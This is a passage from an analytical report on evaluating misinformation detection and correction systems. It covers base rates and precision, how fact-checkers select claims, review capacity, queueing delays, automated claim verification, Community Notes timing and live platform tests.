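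The same problem affects detectors of other rare things. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-generated media with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. If 1% of items are AI-generated, only about 48% of its alerts are right. AUC does not depend on the base rate, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes, so it is useful for comparing detectors but cannot show how many alerts would be right. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that they also mislead if the test data contain too many threats. It advises researchers to discuss false alarms relative to the number of harmless items, so that readers can see how much work the false alarms would create.

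### How common misinformation is

The 0.5% in the example is an assumption. Published estimates run from well under 1% to 25%, largely because they measure different things.

The broadest recent estimate is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Science Feedback collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, mostly by keyword search, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. It then drew 500 posts at random per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers classified them. The main estimate is the share of false or misleading posts among all posts rated false or misleading, credible or unverifiable. A wider estimate adds abusive posts and borderline posts, which support a misleading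 narrative without an outright falsehood. The last column gives the precision that the example detector would have at the main estimate.

| Platform | False or misleading | Also borderline or abusive | Precision of the example detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% | 86% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% | 77% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% | 73% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% | 69% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% | 61% |
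| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% | 16% |

These are shares of what people see on contested topics, not of all posts. Half of the keywords were either ambiguous or, like "climate scam", used mostly in false claims, and the team excluded entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts.

Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, analysed the same project's data from spring 2025 and calculated the share in two ways. On TikTok, the share of false or misleading posts was 20.1% by the main definition and 11.2% when calculated over all the posts that fact-checkers had annotated. Allowing for the choice of keywords widened the 95% interval for the 20.1% figure from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. The share differed even more between countries, at 43.1% on French TikTok and 7.6% on Polish TikTok.

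Falsehoods can be common among posts on contested topics and still be rare overall. Suppose 4% of a platform's posts concern such topics and 12.5% of those are false. If the other posts contain no falsehoods, the overall base rate is 0.5%, as in the example. The platform could run the detector only on the 40,000 posts about those topics. The detector would still raise 4,750 correct alerts but only 1,750 false ones, for a precision of 73%. This assumes that the topic filter makes no mistakes and that the false alarm rate stays at 5%. That rate would probably rise, because true posts about vaccines or migration resemble false ones more than holiday photographs do.

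The definition of "false" can matter just as much. Vaccine Nation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* summarises a 2024 paper in *Science* by Allen, Watts and Rand, who studied 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that people shared widely on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%, while links to low-credibility sites received 5.1%. The example detector's precision would be about 5% at a prevalence of 0.3% and 50% at 5.1%. The 0.3% figure is a minimum because it excludes false links that nobody checked. It also doesn't capture all the harm, since the researchers estimated, according to MIT Sloan, that vaccine-sceptical content without a fact-checker's flag reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged links did.

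Surveys produce much larger numbers because they count people rather than posts. *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains*, a systematic review, found that between 10% and 87% of respondents reported encountering health misinformation, with a pooled estimate of 59%. Someone who sees 100 posts a day at a base rate of 0.5% will meet about 15 false ones a month, so survey figures can be high even when false posts are rare.

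### What fact-checkers choose to check

Archives contain only claims that fact-checkers selected, so they differ from a platform's stream in more than their balance. Full Fact (2025) says its team can review only a tiny fraction of the available content. According to Poynter's *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, by Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield (2025), fact-checkers try to focus on the information that could do the most harm. Fact-checkers also do not publish every investigation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that this biases published checks towards false claims and clear-cut cases.

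Fact-checkers choose claims partly by how far they have spread. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a selection method that fact-checkers have tried in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. They ask whether a claim creates a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act on it. They answer the second question by looking at the claim's spread and how people responded. The number of believers needed depends on the harm, from one for an attack on a restaurant to thousands for an effective consumer boycott.

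Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, examined 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that researchers had recorded on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, whether or not anyone had checked them. Fact-checkers had covered 63 (47%). The median checked rumour had 9,613 posts, compared with 1,687 for the median unchecked one. The dataset left out rumours with very little spread, so fact-checkers probably covered a smaller share of all election rumours.

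These totals include posts made after the fact-check, which may have kept the rumour circulating. Early spread was a much weaker predictor. Fact-checkers covered 54% of the rumours with an above-average number of posts in the first 24 hours and 45% of the others. The type of claim mattered more, and fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting. An archive of these fact-checks would contain mostly larger rumours, but with large gaps that size doesn't explain.

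Different fact-checkers also select different claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and found that only about 6.5% of the claims matched. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a match, 228 had a different rating, but nearly all the differences came from the rating scales, the timing or the exact claim, and only one was a real contradiction. Overlap was similar in *FACTors* (Altuncu, 2025), which collected 118,112 claims from 39 organisations. Only 7,327 of them concerned a claim that more than one organisation had checked.

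The overlap gives a rough idea of how many claims go unchecked. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. By the same method, if Snopes and PolitiFact had drawn their claims independently from one pool, the pool would hold about 166,000 claims (11,639 × 10,710 / 749), of which the two together checked about 13%. The estimate is crude because PolitiFact concentrates on politics, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high, while a shared preference for popular claims has the opposite effect.

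Archives contain especially few true claims that people doubt. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65% of Snopes's articles and 10.95% of PolitiFact's gave a verdict of true or mostly true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied X users' requests for the platform's chatbot, Grok, to check posts. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, and in a sample, Perplexity's model agreed with only 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Still, true posts that attract doubt seem to be common, and a detector is especially likely to flag them wrongly. A test that takes its true items from a newswire contains few such posts, so it may underestimate the false alarm rate.

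### Scores for a fixed number of reviews

Staff can check only some of the 54,500 alerts in the example, even though a quick review takes less time than a published fact-check. Morris (2025), in *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference*, reports that Full Fact checked 2,596 cases in six years of Meta's fact-checking programme, a little over one a day. According to Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, the number of active fact-checking projects worldwide fell from 464 in 2024 to 437.

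Useful scores therefore measure performance on the alerts that reviewers will reach. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked alerts that are correct. Recall at a fixed capacity is the share of all false posts that reviewers find when they check a fixed number of alerts. The detector's 95% recall and 5% false alarm rate don't determine either score, because they don't show how it ranks the posts above its threshold. The table adds a hypothetical ranking with the same totals.

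| Alerts reviewed, from the top | False posts found | Precision at k | Recall at this capacity | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 6% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 900 | 45% | 18% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| 54,500 (all) | 4,750 | 8.7% | 95% | 95% |

With 500 reviews a day, the platform would find only 6% of its false posts, even though the detector flags 95% of them. A second detector with the same recall and false alarm rate might rank its alerts in random order. Its top 500 alerts would then contain about 44 false posts, and recall at that capacity would be below 1%. The two detectors would get the same scores on a balanced test that reported only recall, precision and F1.

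Precision at k takes little extra work to measure on a live platform because reviewers already check those alerts. Recall also requires checking a random sample of unflagged posts, which must be very large when false posts are rare. In the example, the 945,500 unflagged posts contain 250 false ones. A random sample of 10,000 would include only two or three, far too few for a reliable estimate. Sampling more heavily among posts just below the threshold would find more false posts.

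Thresholds can also change with circumstances, as Arya and colleagues suggest for RealTiCheck. Increasing reviews from 2,000 to 10,000 would find another 2,100 false posts and add 5,900 reviews of true ones, nearly three for each false post found. That may be too many on an ordinary day but worthwhile during a flood or a riot. The base rate may change at the same time. If false posts rose to 2% of the stream, the original threshold would produce 19,000 correct alerts and 49,000 incorrect ones, so precision would rise to 28% with the same detector. An emergency plan therefore needs extra reviewers as well as a lower threshold.

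A detector can also leave some posts unlabeled. Suppose it labels the top 500 posts false, sends the next 9,500 to reviewers and takes no action on the rest. Only 60% of the 500 labels would be correct, which is too low for automatic labeling, so the platform should send those posts to reviewers too. The remaining 990,000 posts would include 2,000 false ones, or 0.2%, so taking no action on a post is not evidence that it is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* makes the same point about images and recommends using detection mainly to trigger closer review.

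None of these scores depends on how many people will see a post. *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (2017) proposes choosing stories for fact-checking by the number of people each is likely to misinform, estimated from views and users' reports. A post with a 60% chance of being false and 1,000 expected views would lead to about 600 views of a falsehood, while one with a 20% chance and 50,000 expected views would lead to about 10,000. Reviewing the second post first lowers precision at k but protects more readers.

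### Does low precision matter if people review the alerts?

Low precision is less harmful when a detector only ranks posts for human review, because a reviewer can clear a true post before the platform acts on it. A detector whose alerts are mostly wrong can still save reviewers a great deal of work. In the example, a reviewer would find about 17 false posts in 200 random alerts, compared with one in 200 random posts.

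The argument depends on reviewers having enough time. At five minutes each, 54,500 alerts would take about 570 eight-hour shifts a day. A smaller team will reach only the top of the list, where precision matters. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also warns that frequent false alarms overload staff, reduce trust in the system and may lead people to ignore real alerts.

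Reviewers make mistakes too, and when precision is low they see more true posts that they could mislabel. Suppose they label 95% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones as false, independently of the detector's errors. If they checked all 54,500 alerts, they would label about 4,510 false posts and 2,490 true ones as false, so more than a third of those labels would be wrong. If they checked only the top 2,000, they would label 855 false posts and 55 true ones as false, and 94% of those labels would be right. If the platform also limited the distribution of posts awaiting review, each false alarm would reduce a true post's audience.

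Many alerts may also concern posts that nobody can check. The Canadian news site National Observer reported on Full Fact's first six months in Facebook's fact-checking programme, from January to June 2019. Most of the content that Facebook supplied for review could not be fact-checked, often because it expressed an opinion or made no factual claim. Full Fact asked Facebook to develop better tools for finding potentially harmful false content. It published 96 fact-checks, rating 59 false and 19 a mixture of true and false. If both ratings count as correct alerts, the queue's precision would be 81% based on the published checks alone, even though most of the items in it could not be checked.

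## Where the time goes between a post and its correction

Time passes before an alert reaches a reviewer's queue, and more passes before readers see a correction. The full delay runs from posting until readers see a label or correction, or until the platform reduces the post's distribution. It has six parts, and tests on archives can measure only some of them.

| Part of the delay | What happens | What an archive test can measure |
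|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The post reaches the detector, or a person notices it | Nothing, because every item is already in the file |
| Queue | The post waits for a free processor | Nothing, unless researchers replay the full stream at its original speed |
| Processing | The detector computes its answer | The running time, on the researchers' own hardware |
| Evidence search | The system finds and reads relevant pages | Usually only a lookup in a stored collection |
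| Human review | People check the post, write a correction or approve one | Past delays, if the archive has timestamps for these steps |
| Display | The platform publishes the correction | Usually nothing, since few archives record it |

### Why a queue grows suddenly

Suppose a detector takes a tenth of a second per post on average, so it can process ten posts a second. If posts arrived at perfectly even intervals, no queue would form below that rate. But real posts arrive irregularly, and the detector can't use its idle time to process posts that haven't arrived yet. Every cluster of posts therefore leaves a backlog, which takes longer to clear when the detector has less spare capacity.

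A standard formula from queueing theory gives the size of the effect. Let s be the average processing time, λ the number of posts arriving per second and T the average delay from arrival to answer. On average, λT posts are in the system at any moment. A new post has to wait for all of them and then for its own processing, so T = s + λTs. Writing ρ for the load λs, the share of capacity in use, gives

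T = s / (1 − ρ)

The formula assumes that posts arrive at random and that processing times vary widely.

| Posts per second | Load | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 1 second |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 seconds |

Going from five posts a second to nine adds less than a second. The next 10% increase multiplies the delay by ten.

When posts arrive faster than ten a second, the queue keeps growing. If a major news event brings 12 posts a second for an hour, 7,200 posts are waiting at the end, and the last of them waits 12 minutes. If the rate then drops to eight a second, the backlog takes another hour to clear. An archive test would still measure a tenth of a second per post throughout. Overload also tends to come when news breaks, which is when people share rumours most heavily.

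Alerts also queue for human review. In the earlier example, a team that can review 2,000 alerts a day receives 54,500, so its backlog would grow by about 26 days' work every day unless it chose some alerts to ignore.

### Dropping data to keep a promise

A computer system can make the same choice. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Rumours with Latency Guarantees using Massive Streaming Data*, built a detector that discards some of its input whenever it risks missing a deadline. (They are a different team from the one behind the 2017 Twitter studies.)

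The detector treats Twitter as a network that links users, tweets, hashtags and web articles. It looks for small patterns that often accompany rumours, such as a tweet that contains a link, a hashtag and the name of a famous person. It then checks the accounts and posts in the pattern for unusual activity, such as a sudden jump in a tweet's reposts.

The system monitors how many links are waiting in its buffer and, when the backlog threatens the deadline, calculates how many to drop. If 12 links arrive per second and it can process ten, it must drop at least two in 12, or about 17 in every batch of 100. It chooses them using a table of how often links of the same type, at the same position in a batch, have contributed to a rumour that the detector found. Links between users and tweets might score high, for example, and links between tweets and hashtags low.

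The team tested the system on 4 million tweets containing about 1,022 rumours, using a four-core computer and a one-second limit. They compared it with an older version of the detector that recomputes its scores from the full history.

| Set-up | F-score | Precision | Recall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming detector, least useful data dropped | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | About 1 second |
| Streaming detector, random data dropped | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.74 | About 1 second |
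| Older detector, least useful data dropped | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1 hour |
| Older detector, nothing dropped | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The first two rows differ only in what the system discards, so careful selection accounts for the 12-point difference between them. The effect of meeting the deadline is harder to isolate. The F-score is five points lower in the first row than in the last, but those rows differ in both the detector and the data dropped, and the team does not report a run of the streaming detector on all the data. Recall fell most, with the slow system missing three rumours in 100 and the fast one missing ten.

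The fast system is still the better choice on most platforms. After 1 hour and 52 minutes, a tweet with the median half-life of 80 minutes has about 38% of its views still to come. By the reach-based measure described earlier, the slow system could therefore put warnings on about 37% of all views of false posts, and the fast one on about 90%.

The F-score falls further when deadlines are tighter and traffic is uneven. With a limit of one millisecond, bursts in arrivals lowered it by one to ten points in all six settings the team tried. The usefulness table is another weak point, because it counts only rumours that the detector found. If a new kind of rumour spreads through links rated as useless, the system will discard the evidence, miss the rumour and leave the low rating in place. Nguyen and colleagues recompute the cut-off when the ratings change, but this does not help if the new rumours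 never affect the ratings.

### One minute and one graphics card

Evidence-based detectors take much longer per item because they have to process the evidence as well as the claim. In 2025, the AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in checking real claims against web pages, allowed entrants an average of 60 seconds per claim on a single Nvidia A10 graphics card with 23 GB of memory, using only models with openly available weights (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*). The limits were a response to the 2024 competition, in which most teams relied on very large models. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) had warned that these might be too expensive for smaller fact-checking organisations.

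Ullrich and Drchal's system won. It cuts the available web pages into passages of about 2,000 characters, retrieves the ten that best combine relevance with variety, and gives them to Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter language model. In a single response, the model writes questions about the claim, answers them from the passages and chooses a verdict. The system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict matches the human label and its evidence is good enough. The table shows the results on 1,000 new claims.

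| System | 2025 score | Score by the 2024 method | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU (winner) | 0.33 | 0.41 | 54 |
| HUMANE | 0.27 | 0.45 | 29 |
| yellow flash | 0.25 | 0.16 | 32 |
| FZIGOT | 0.24 | 0.46 | 19 |
| EFC | 0.20 | 0.49 | 7 |
| checkmate | 0.20 | 0.38 | 22 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.20 | 0.50 | 34 |

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give the winning score as 33.17%. The 2024 winner scored 63%, but the drop does not measure the effect of the limits because the scoring method also changed. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the 2024 score compared the wording of a system's evidence with that of human annotators, while the 2025 score uses a language model to judge the evidence. Under the 2024 method, the organisers' baseline would have come first.

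Running different models in the same pipeline is a better test of the limits. On the development claims, Ullrich and Drchal's system scored 0.42 with the small Qwen3 model, 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.39 with a Llama model five times the size of Qwen3. All three used the same retrieved passages, so the restriction to one graphics card did not measurably lower the score. However, Qwen3 is newer, and Ullrich and Drchal acknowledge that its training data probably cover more of the 2025 claims. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised the score by only 0.01, so they recommend switching this off to save time.

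Even at 54 seconds per claim, one card could process at most 1,600 claims a day, and checking all 54,500 alerts in the earlier example would take 35 cards. Queueing also adds delay. If claims arrived at random moments, averaging one per minute, the card would be busy 90% of the time and the formula would give an average delay of nine minutes. If every claim took exactly 54 seconds, the average would still be about five minutes.

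The 60 seconds also leave out most of the evidence search. The organisers supplied a collection of web pages that teams could index in advance, so the winning system found its passages in under a second. Searching the live web takes far longer. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, timed five AI systems that research a health post and draft a correction. The systems took 46 to 153 seconds on a much more powerful graphics card, and spent 45 to 61% of that time searching and opening pages. Their own system averaged 113 seconds, with 8 spent on searches, 55 on reading pages and 50 on the model's computation. A faster chip would shorten only the computation.

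### Checking speech as people talk

Live speech leaves little time for any of these steps. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that transcribes an audio stream, identifies who is speaking and splits the transcript into sentences. A language model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. A classifier picks out sentences worth checking, and the language model turns each into search questions. The system then queries several search engines. A second classifier decides whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim, and the majority determines the verdict.

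V and Setty ran LiveFC on the first US presidential debate of 2024. It found all 30 claims that PolitiFact checked, and its verdicts on them reached a macro-F1 of 83.92 out of 100. With only 30 claims, though, a single verdict changes accuracy by more than three points. On the system's standard test set, which has 38 checkable claims, the verdict classifier scored 70.8.

The system also produced verdicts on 661 other claims, and marked more than half of all 691 as disputed. V and Setty admit that some of the claims it picks out are not significant, and they removed these afterwards. During the 90-minute broadcast, a newsroom would have received more than seven verdicts a minute, too fast for anyone to review. LiveFC may therefore be most useful for alerting fact-checkers to claims they would have missed, which is how the Danish fact-checking organisation Tjekdet used it in a pilot during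 the June 2024 European elections.

V and Setty say the checks happen "within seconds" but do not report a measured delay. A measurement would be especially useful for speech because the whole audience hears a claim at once, and a verdict that arrives two minutes later can reach only the people still watching.

### The hours that people take

The machine stages take seconds or minutes, while the human stages often take hours or days. The best public record of the human stages comes from Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X publishes the data, including timestamps for each note and each change in its status.

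In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) analysed 30,791 English notes on 25,484 health posts, covering the system's history up to August 2025. They split the delay into the time before someone wrote the first note and the time before raters reached a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful".

| | Post to first note | First note to first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter, within | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
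| Half, within | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Three quarters, within | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| Nine in ten, within | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

Wu and colleagues put the median total at 17.6 hours, which is the sum of the median writing and rating times. Medians do not generally add up this way, so the real median could be higher or lower. For example, if three notes take 1, 2 and 9 hours to write and 1, 9 and 2 hours to rate, respectively, both medians are 2 hours but the median total is 11.

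A larger problem is that 87.9% of the notes never reached a verdict, so the rating times cover only the minority that did. If the other notes were counted as still waiting, the median note would never get a verdict. Some of the verdicts were also "not helpful", so readers never saw those notes, and only about one note in ten was displayed.

The shorter delays in the 2026 figures are not good evidence that volunteers became faster. Fu and colleagues extended the data to October 2025, with 48,295 notes, and found median delays of 6.1 to 7.1 hours to the first note, depending on whether the post had text only, a picture or a video. The verdict took another 6.4 to 7.3 hours. These medians include only notes that received a verdict, and the share without one had hardly changed, at 86.9%. Early notes are more likely to succeed, so leaving out the unsuccessful ones shortens the average wait.

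Notes are slow to appear on posts in general, not only on health posts. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined about 1.8 million notes on all topics. Posts that eventually received a helpful note got it after a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7 hours. The mean is much higher because some notes appear many days after the post. Notes that came later succeeded less often, which supports the explanation for the 2026 figures.

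Professional fact-checkers take longer. In Wack and colleagues' study of the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check came four days after the rumour first appeared. Earlier estimates for Snopes range from about 25 to 54 hours. A note's delay is measured from a single post, while the midterm study measured from the start of a whole story. A volunteer who finds a new post repeating an old rumour can link to an existing fact-check and finish within minutes. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of notes use a fact-checking source, so part of the crowd's speed depends on professionals' slower work.

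Finally, X takes time to display a note after raters have approved it. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, estimates that new ratings take about 20 minutes to reach the scoring program, and that X then holds an approved note for 30 to 60 minutes before showing it. An ordinary tweet gets about 43% of its views during this combined delay of about 65 minutes, so even a note written and approved at the moment of posting would miss those views.

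### What a correction prevents

Corrections reduce spread once readers can see them. Laprevotte reports that three studies (Chuai and colleagues, 2024; Renault and colleagues, 2024; Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62%. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report a drop of about 50% in shares and smaller declines in replies and views. They add that authors often retract a post after it receives a note, which stops its spread.

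These percentages apply only to what happens after the note appears. According to Laprevotte, notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement (likes, replies and reshares). If 80% of reshares happen before the note and the note prevents 45 to 62% of the rest, it prevents 9 to 12% of all reshares.

That calculation treats the 80% as a share of the engagement the post would have had without a note. If it is instead a share of the engagement the post actually had, the last 20% is what remained after the note reduced it. A note that halves later reshares would then have prevented 20 reshares for every 100 that happened, or 17% of the 120 that would have happened without it. For reductions of 45 to 62%, the note would have prevented 14 to 25% of reshares.

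Laprevotte cites a finding that X never shows a note on 91% of posts with a proposed note. If all posts with a proposed note spread equally far, notes would prevent only 1 to 2% of their reshares overall. This fits another study by Chuai and colleagues, which found that introducing Community Notes reduced total engagement with misinformation only slightly. The comparison is rough, because many posts with a proposed note don't need one. On about 69% of posts with several notes, the note writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading.

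### How many views are left

A half-life model gives a quick estimate of what a delayed correction can still achieve. If a post collects half of its views in time h, and half of the remainder in each further period h, the share of views still to come after a delay t is

2^(−t/h)

The table applies this to the delays described above. The middle column uses the median half-life of 80 minutes that Pfeffer and colleagues measured for tweets.

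| Delay | Example | Views left, 80-minute half-life | Views left, 6.6-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | AI drafts a correction | 98% | Over 99% |
| 65 minutes | X's intake and holding time alone | 57% | 89% |
| 3.4 hours | Fastest quarter of first notes on health posts | 17% | 70% |
| 10.4 hours | Median first note on a health post | 0.4% | 34% |
| 15.3 hours | Median first helpful note, all topics | 0.04% | 20% |
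| 4 days | Median fact-check in the 2022 midterms | About 0 | Under 0.01% |

If posts had an 80-minute half-life, a typical helpful note would arrive when only one view in 2,500 was left, and Community Notes would be almost useless. That contradicts the estimate that about 20% of engagement is still to come when the note arrives. For 20% to remain after 15.3 hours, the half-life would have to be about 6.6 hours, the value in the last column. This is only a rough estimate because the 20% and the 15.3 hours come from different samples, but posts that receive helpful notes clearly keep their audience much longer than ordinary tweets.

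One reason is selection, since a post has to be popular before volunteers write notes on it and enough people rate them. The other is that a viral post can go through several waves of views, each started by a large account or a news report, whereas the half-life model assumes that the rate of new views falls from the start.

Suppose a false post gets 10,000 views in its first 80 minutes. The half-life model predicts 10,000 more, with about 900 of them still to come after six hours. If a celebrity then reposts it and it gains another million views, a correction added just before the repost could reach all of them, about 1,100 times as many as the model predicts. The model is therefore least reliable for the posts on which late corrections are most valuable, and a platform that uses it to set priorities could neglect old posts that might spread again. Tracking each post's views over time, to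 see whether the rate is rising or falling, is a better guide than a fixed half-life.

A note reduces a post's views by less than it reduces its shares, so many people will still see the post, but with the correction beside it. A measure based only on spread does not capture their exposure to the correction.

### Publishing notes by precedent

Drafting a note with AI can shorten the first human stage, but the draft then has to wait for raters. Laprevotte's November 2026 paper proposes using ratings that X already has to shorten that wait.

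X's main scoring program explains each rating as the sum of several parts. One is how generous the rater usually is, and another is how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. What remains after subtracting these is the note's own helpfulness, and the program publishes the note if this reaches 0.40 and the note does not lean too far to one side. To avoid being misled by a handful of ratings, the program pulls the helpfulness score towards zero. For a note with k ratings and an average remainder of r̄, the score is

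r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

The effect is as if about nine additional people had rated every note at zero. A note whose average remainder is 0.5, above the 0.40 threshold, scores 0.26 after ten ratings. It needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, even if every group of raters likes it equally. A note with an average of 0.45 needs 72.

Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only this test, and about a third of them would have passed with more ratings of the same quality. Waiting longer did not help many of these notes. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

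The proposed rule compares a note with notes that X has already published. It describes each note by eight numbers: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings and the number of ratings from strongly partisan users, each counted separately for the two sides of X's viewpoint scale. The rule publishes a new note if it meets four conditions:

- It does at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X published earlier.
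- No note that X rated unhelpful does at least as well as the new note on all eight.
- Its total support is above a minimum equal to about eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass if one more rater on either side strongly opposed it.

The comparison uses only the ratings, so the precedents can be about different topics. Like a court that follows its own earlier decisions, X would have to accept evidence as strong as what it accepted before.

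Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying 857,256 notes from 10 November 2025 to the end of August 2026, using earlier notes as precedents. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, including 69,074 of the 91,670 that X published. Even with X's 65 minutes of intake and holding time added to the rule's time, it would have been first on 69% of the shared notes.

The median gain was small, at 0.9 hours. With the 6.6-hour half-life, showing a note at 14.4 hours instead of 15.3 raises the share of views still to come from 20% to 22%. The rule helps more with the slowest notes. The slowest tenth of the shared notes took more than 35.6 hours on X, compared with more than 18.5 hours under the rule. The largest benefit is that the rule would display 35,945 additional notes, an increase of 39%.

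Publishing more notes would be harmful if the additional notes were worse. To compare their quality, Laprevotte used ratings from users to whom X had shown notes at random, who are less likely to have strong feelings about the topic than people who found the post in their feed. These users rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about as often as notes that only X published (86.5%) but somewhat less often than all of X's published notes (90.8%). Notes rated helpful may still be inaccurate. When Wu and colleagues had language models check health notes that the crowd had rated helpful, only 73% passed tests of relevance, correctness and helpfulness.

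Adding notes early also makes some mistakes permanent. About a third of the notes the rule added early would have failed its test two weeks later, when X locks each note's status. Laprevotte suggests rechecking the notes until then, which would leave 22,351 added notes, 91% of them helpful.

The rule also makes one kind of manipulation harder and another easier. In simulated attacks, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's program, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. The rule would therefore suit a platform that worries more about groups suppressing corrections than about false "corrections" on true posts. The replay cannot show how earlier publication would have changed people's ratings of a note, because X had not published it at that point.

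## Testing on a live platform

Measuring how people react to a correction requires a live test, so Laprevotte's replay could not do it. Researchers have run live tests in several ways, some of which change what users see.

### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, a detector classifies live posts, but the platform does not use its answers. The researchers store the answers and score them once verdicts on the posts are available.

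*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from social services, a model that predicts who will become homeless within a year. In September 2022 the team used it to list 100 people at risk, while officials kept allocating rental assistance in the usual way. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, in line with the team's expected precision of about 20%.

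Twelve people on the list received rental assistance anyway. If the money kept some of them housed, the model was right about their risk, but the test counted those predictions as wrong. A platform would have the same problem if its moderators removed a post before fact-checkers reached a verdict.

Silent running can also reveal faults in an archive. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for testing medical models in hospitals, warns that researchers sometimes exclude cases based on information unavailable at the time of prediction. Misinformation archives have this fault when they include only posts that later received a verdict. A detector running silently must also classify posts that never receive one.

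During silent running, users never see the system's answers, so they cannot react to them. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with engineers, therefore concludes that silent running cannot evaluate products in which users' reactions feed back into the system. It can measure how often a misinformation detector is right, but not whether the detector's labels would change what people share.

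### Holding back a random share

A platform can measure the effect of corrections by showing them to some users and withholding them from others, chosen at random. Twitter staff did this with Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. In a survey reported in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), people who saw a note were 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone. In the live test that followed, users who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the tweets than users who didn't. Processing delays put a few users in the wrong group, so the real effect was probably somewhat larger.

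The live test measures how a note affects a person who sees it. The effect on total spread can be smaller, because many people see a post before its note appears, or larger, because each prevented repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed. Suppose each copy of a post leads to 0.9 further copies on average. One post then results in 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 copies, counting the original. If a note were present from the start and cut reposting by 30%, each copy would lead to 0.63 further copies, and the total would fall to 2.7.

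Prevented reposts also distort the comparison between the groups. When someone who sees the note decides not to repost, their followers in the other group may never see the post. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) advises engineers to check before a randomised test whether treating one user can affect another, and to choose a different design if it can. A platform could withhold notes from a random share of posts rather than of users, which would measure the effect on total spread more directly.

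Both designs leave some people without a correction. In the survey, Wojcik and colleagues excluded tweets that might cause harm and showed the control group the notes at the end. A platform cannot easily show notes later to people who have scrolled past a post.

### Staggered introduction

When a platform introduces a feature in stages, researchers can compare engagement before and after each stage without themselves withholding the feature from anyone. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) used the dates when notes became visible to all US users (6 October 2022) and to users worldwide (11 December 2022).

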